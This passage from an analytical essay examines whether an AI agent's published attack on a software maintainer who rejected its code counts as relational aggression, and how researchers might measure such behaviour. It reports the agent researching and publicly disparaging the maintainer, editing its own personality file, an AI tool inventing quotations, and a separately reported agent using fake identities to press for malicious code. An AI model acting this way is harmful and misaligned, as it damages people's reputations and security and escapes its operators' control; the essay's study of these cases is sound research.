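He was then harmed a second time, apparently without anyone intending it, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site later withdrew the article and apologised. Invented quotations can damage someone's reputation as much as a hostile post, but a reporter who publishes them through carelessness isn't committing aggression.

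### What the operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project "a social experiment" and denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. After the post drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

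The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a plain-English description of its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added.

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each.

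| What may have happened | His odds | Who chose to attack him |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the piece without orders | 75% | The agent, if anyone |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | That person |

His main evidence is a record of the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything. But the operator could have sent a message at any point, and nobody outside has seen the private messages, so the record can't rule out that the operator ordered the post.

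The agent's later apology is also ambiguous. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treats it as a sign that somebody was monitoring the agent. Shambaugh thinks an apology doesn't fit with a person trolling him, and notes that the attack stayed online afterwards, as if nobody was in charge.

### Was it relational aggression?

The post meets the definition in most respects. It named its target and attacked his standing with other programmers and anyone who might look him up. It also seems to have had a purpose. In Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post from the same day, the agent listed its actions under the heading "Counterattack", noted that it had made the criticism "a permanent public record", and planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded. If a classmate had written this about a rumour she had started, it would be strong evidence of her motive.

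There is more doubt about an agent's intent. The internet is full of angry posts by programmers whose work was rejected, and a language model told to blog and not to back down might well produce another, including a list of lessons learned. The agent's actions are better evidence than its words. It researched Shambaugh and put the link where his colleagues would see it. But it apologised when people objected and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else, which doesn't suggest a lasting wish to harm him.

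It seems fair to call the post relational aggression because of what it did, without assuming the agent wanted to hurt anyone. If the operator ordered the post, the case is simpler, because a person used software to attack somebody's reputation.

Either way, the post wasn't covert aggression in Simon's sense, because the agent signed it, addressed Shambaugh by name and said what it wanted, though the operator stayed hidden. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more covert case. An agent invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

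Shambaugh kept the agent out of a group project to protect beginners' chances to learn, and he wasn't trying to hurt anyone. But the exclusion could make him look like the aggressor if we judged it by form alone.

### Could researchers measure it as they do in schools?

Peer nomination doesn't transfer well to AI systems. It works in schools because a whole class watches the same child for months. Each Replika user sees only their own companion, which adapts to them. Researchers can pool users' reports to judge the app as a product, but nobody in the sample has watched a single Replika interact with several people.

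Agents that work in public come closer, since many maintainers can watch the same account. But the account may not belong to a stable individual. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between language models from several companies, and both the operator and the agent could rewrite its personality file. If maintainers had named it as aggressive in February, their ratings might not have described the agent using the account in March. An agent using false identities would also escape nomination, as Ella did.

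Reports from the targets are easier to adapt to AI systems. A researcher can ask users whether an AI companion has discouraged them from seeing a friend, as questionnaires already ask people about their partners. Users can also share the conversation, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on the users' memory or their guess about the motive.

To learn how common attacks like the one on Shambaugh are, researchers need to know how many agents had the same opportunity. If 20 agents had their code rejected that month and one attacked a maintainer, the rate was 5%. If 10,000 did, it was 0.01%. Nobody has published this number, but researchers could estimate the rate on a closed copy of the internet by rejecting the same code hundreds of times while varying the reason given and the agent's personality file.
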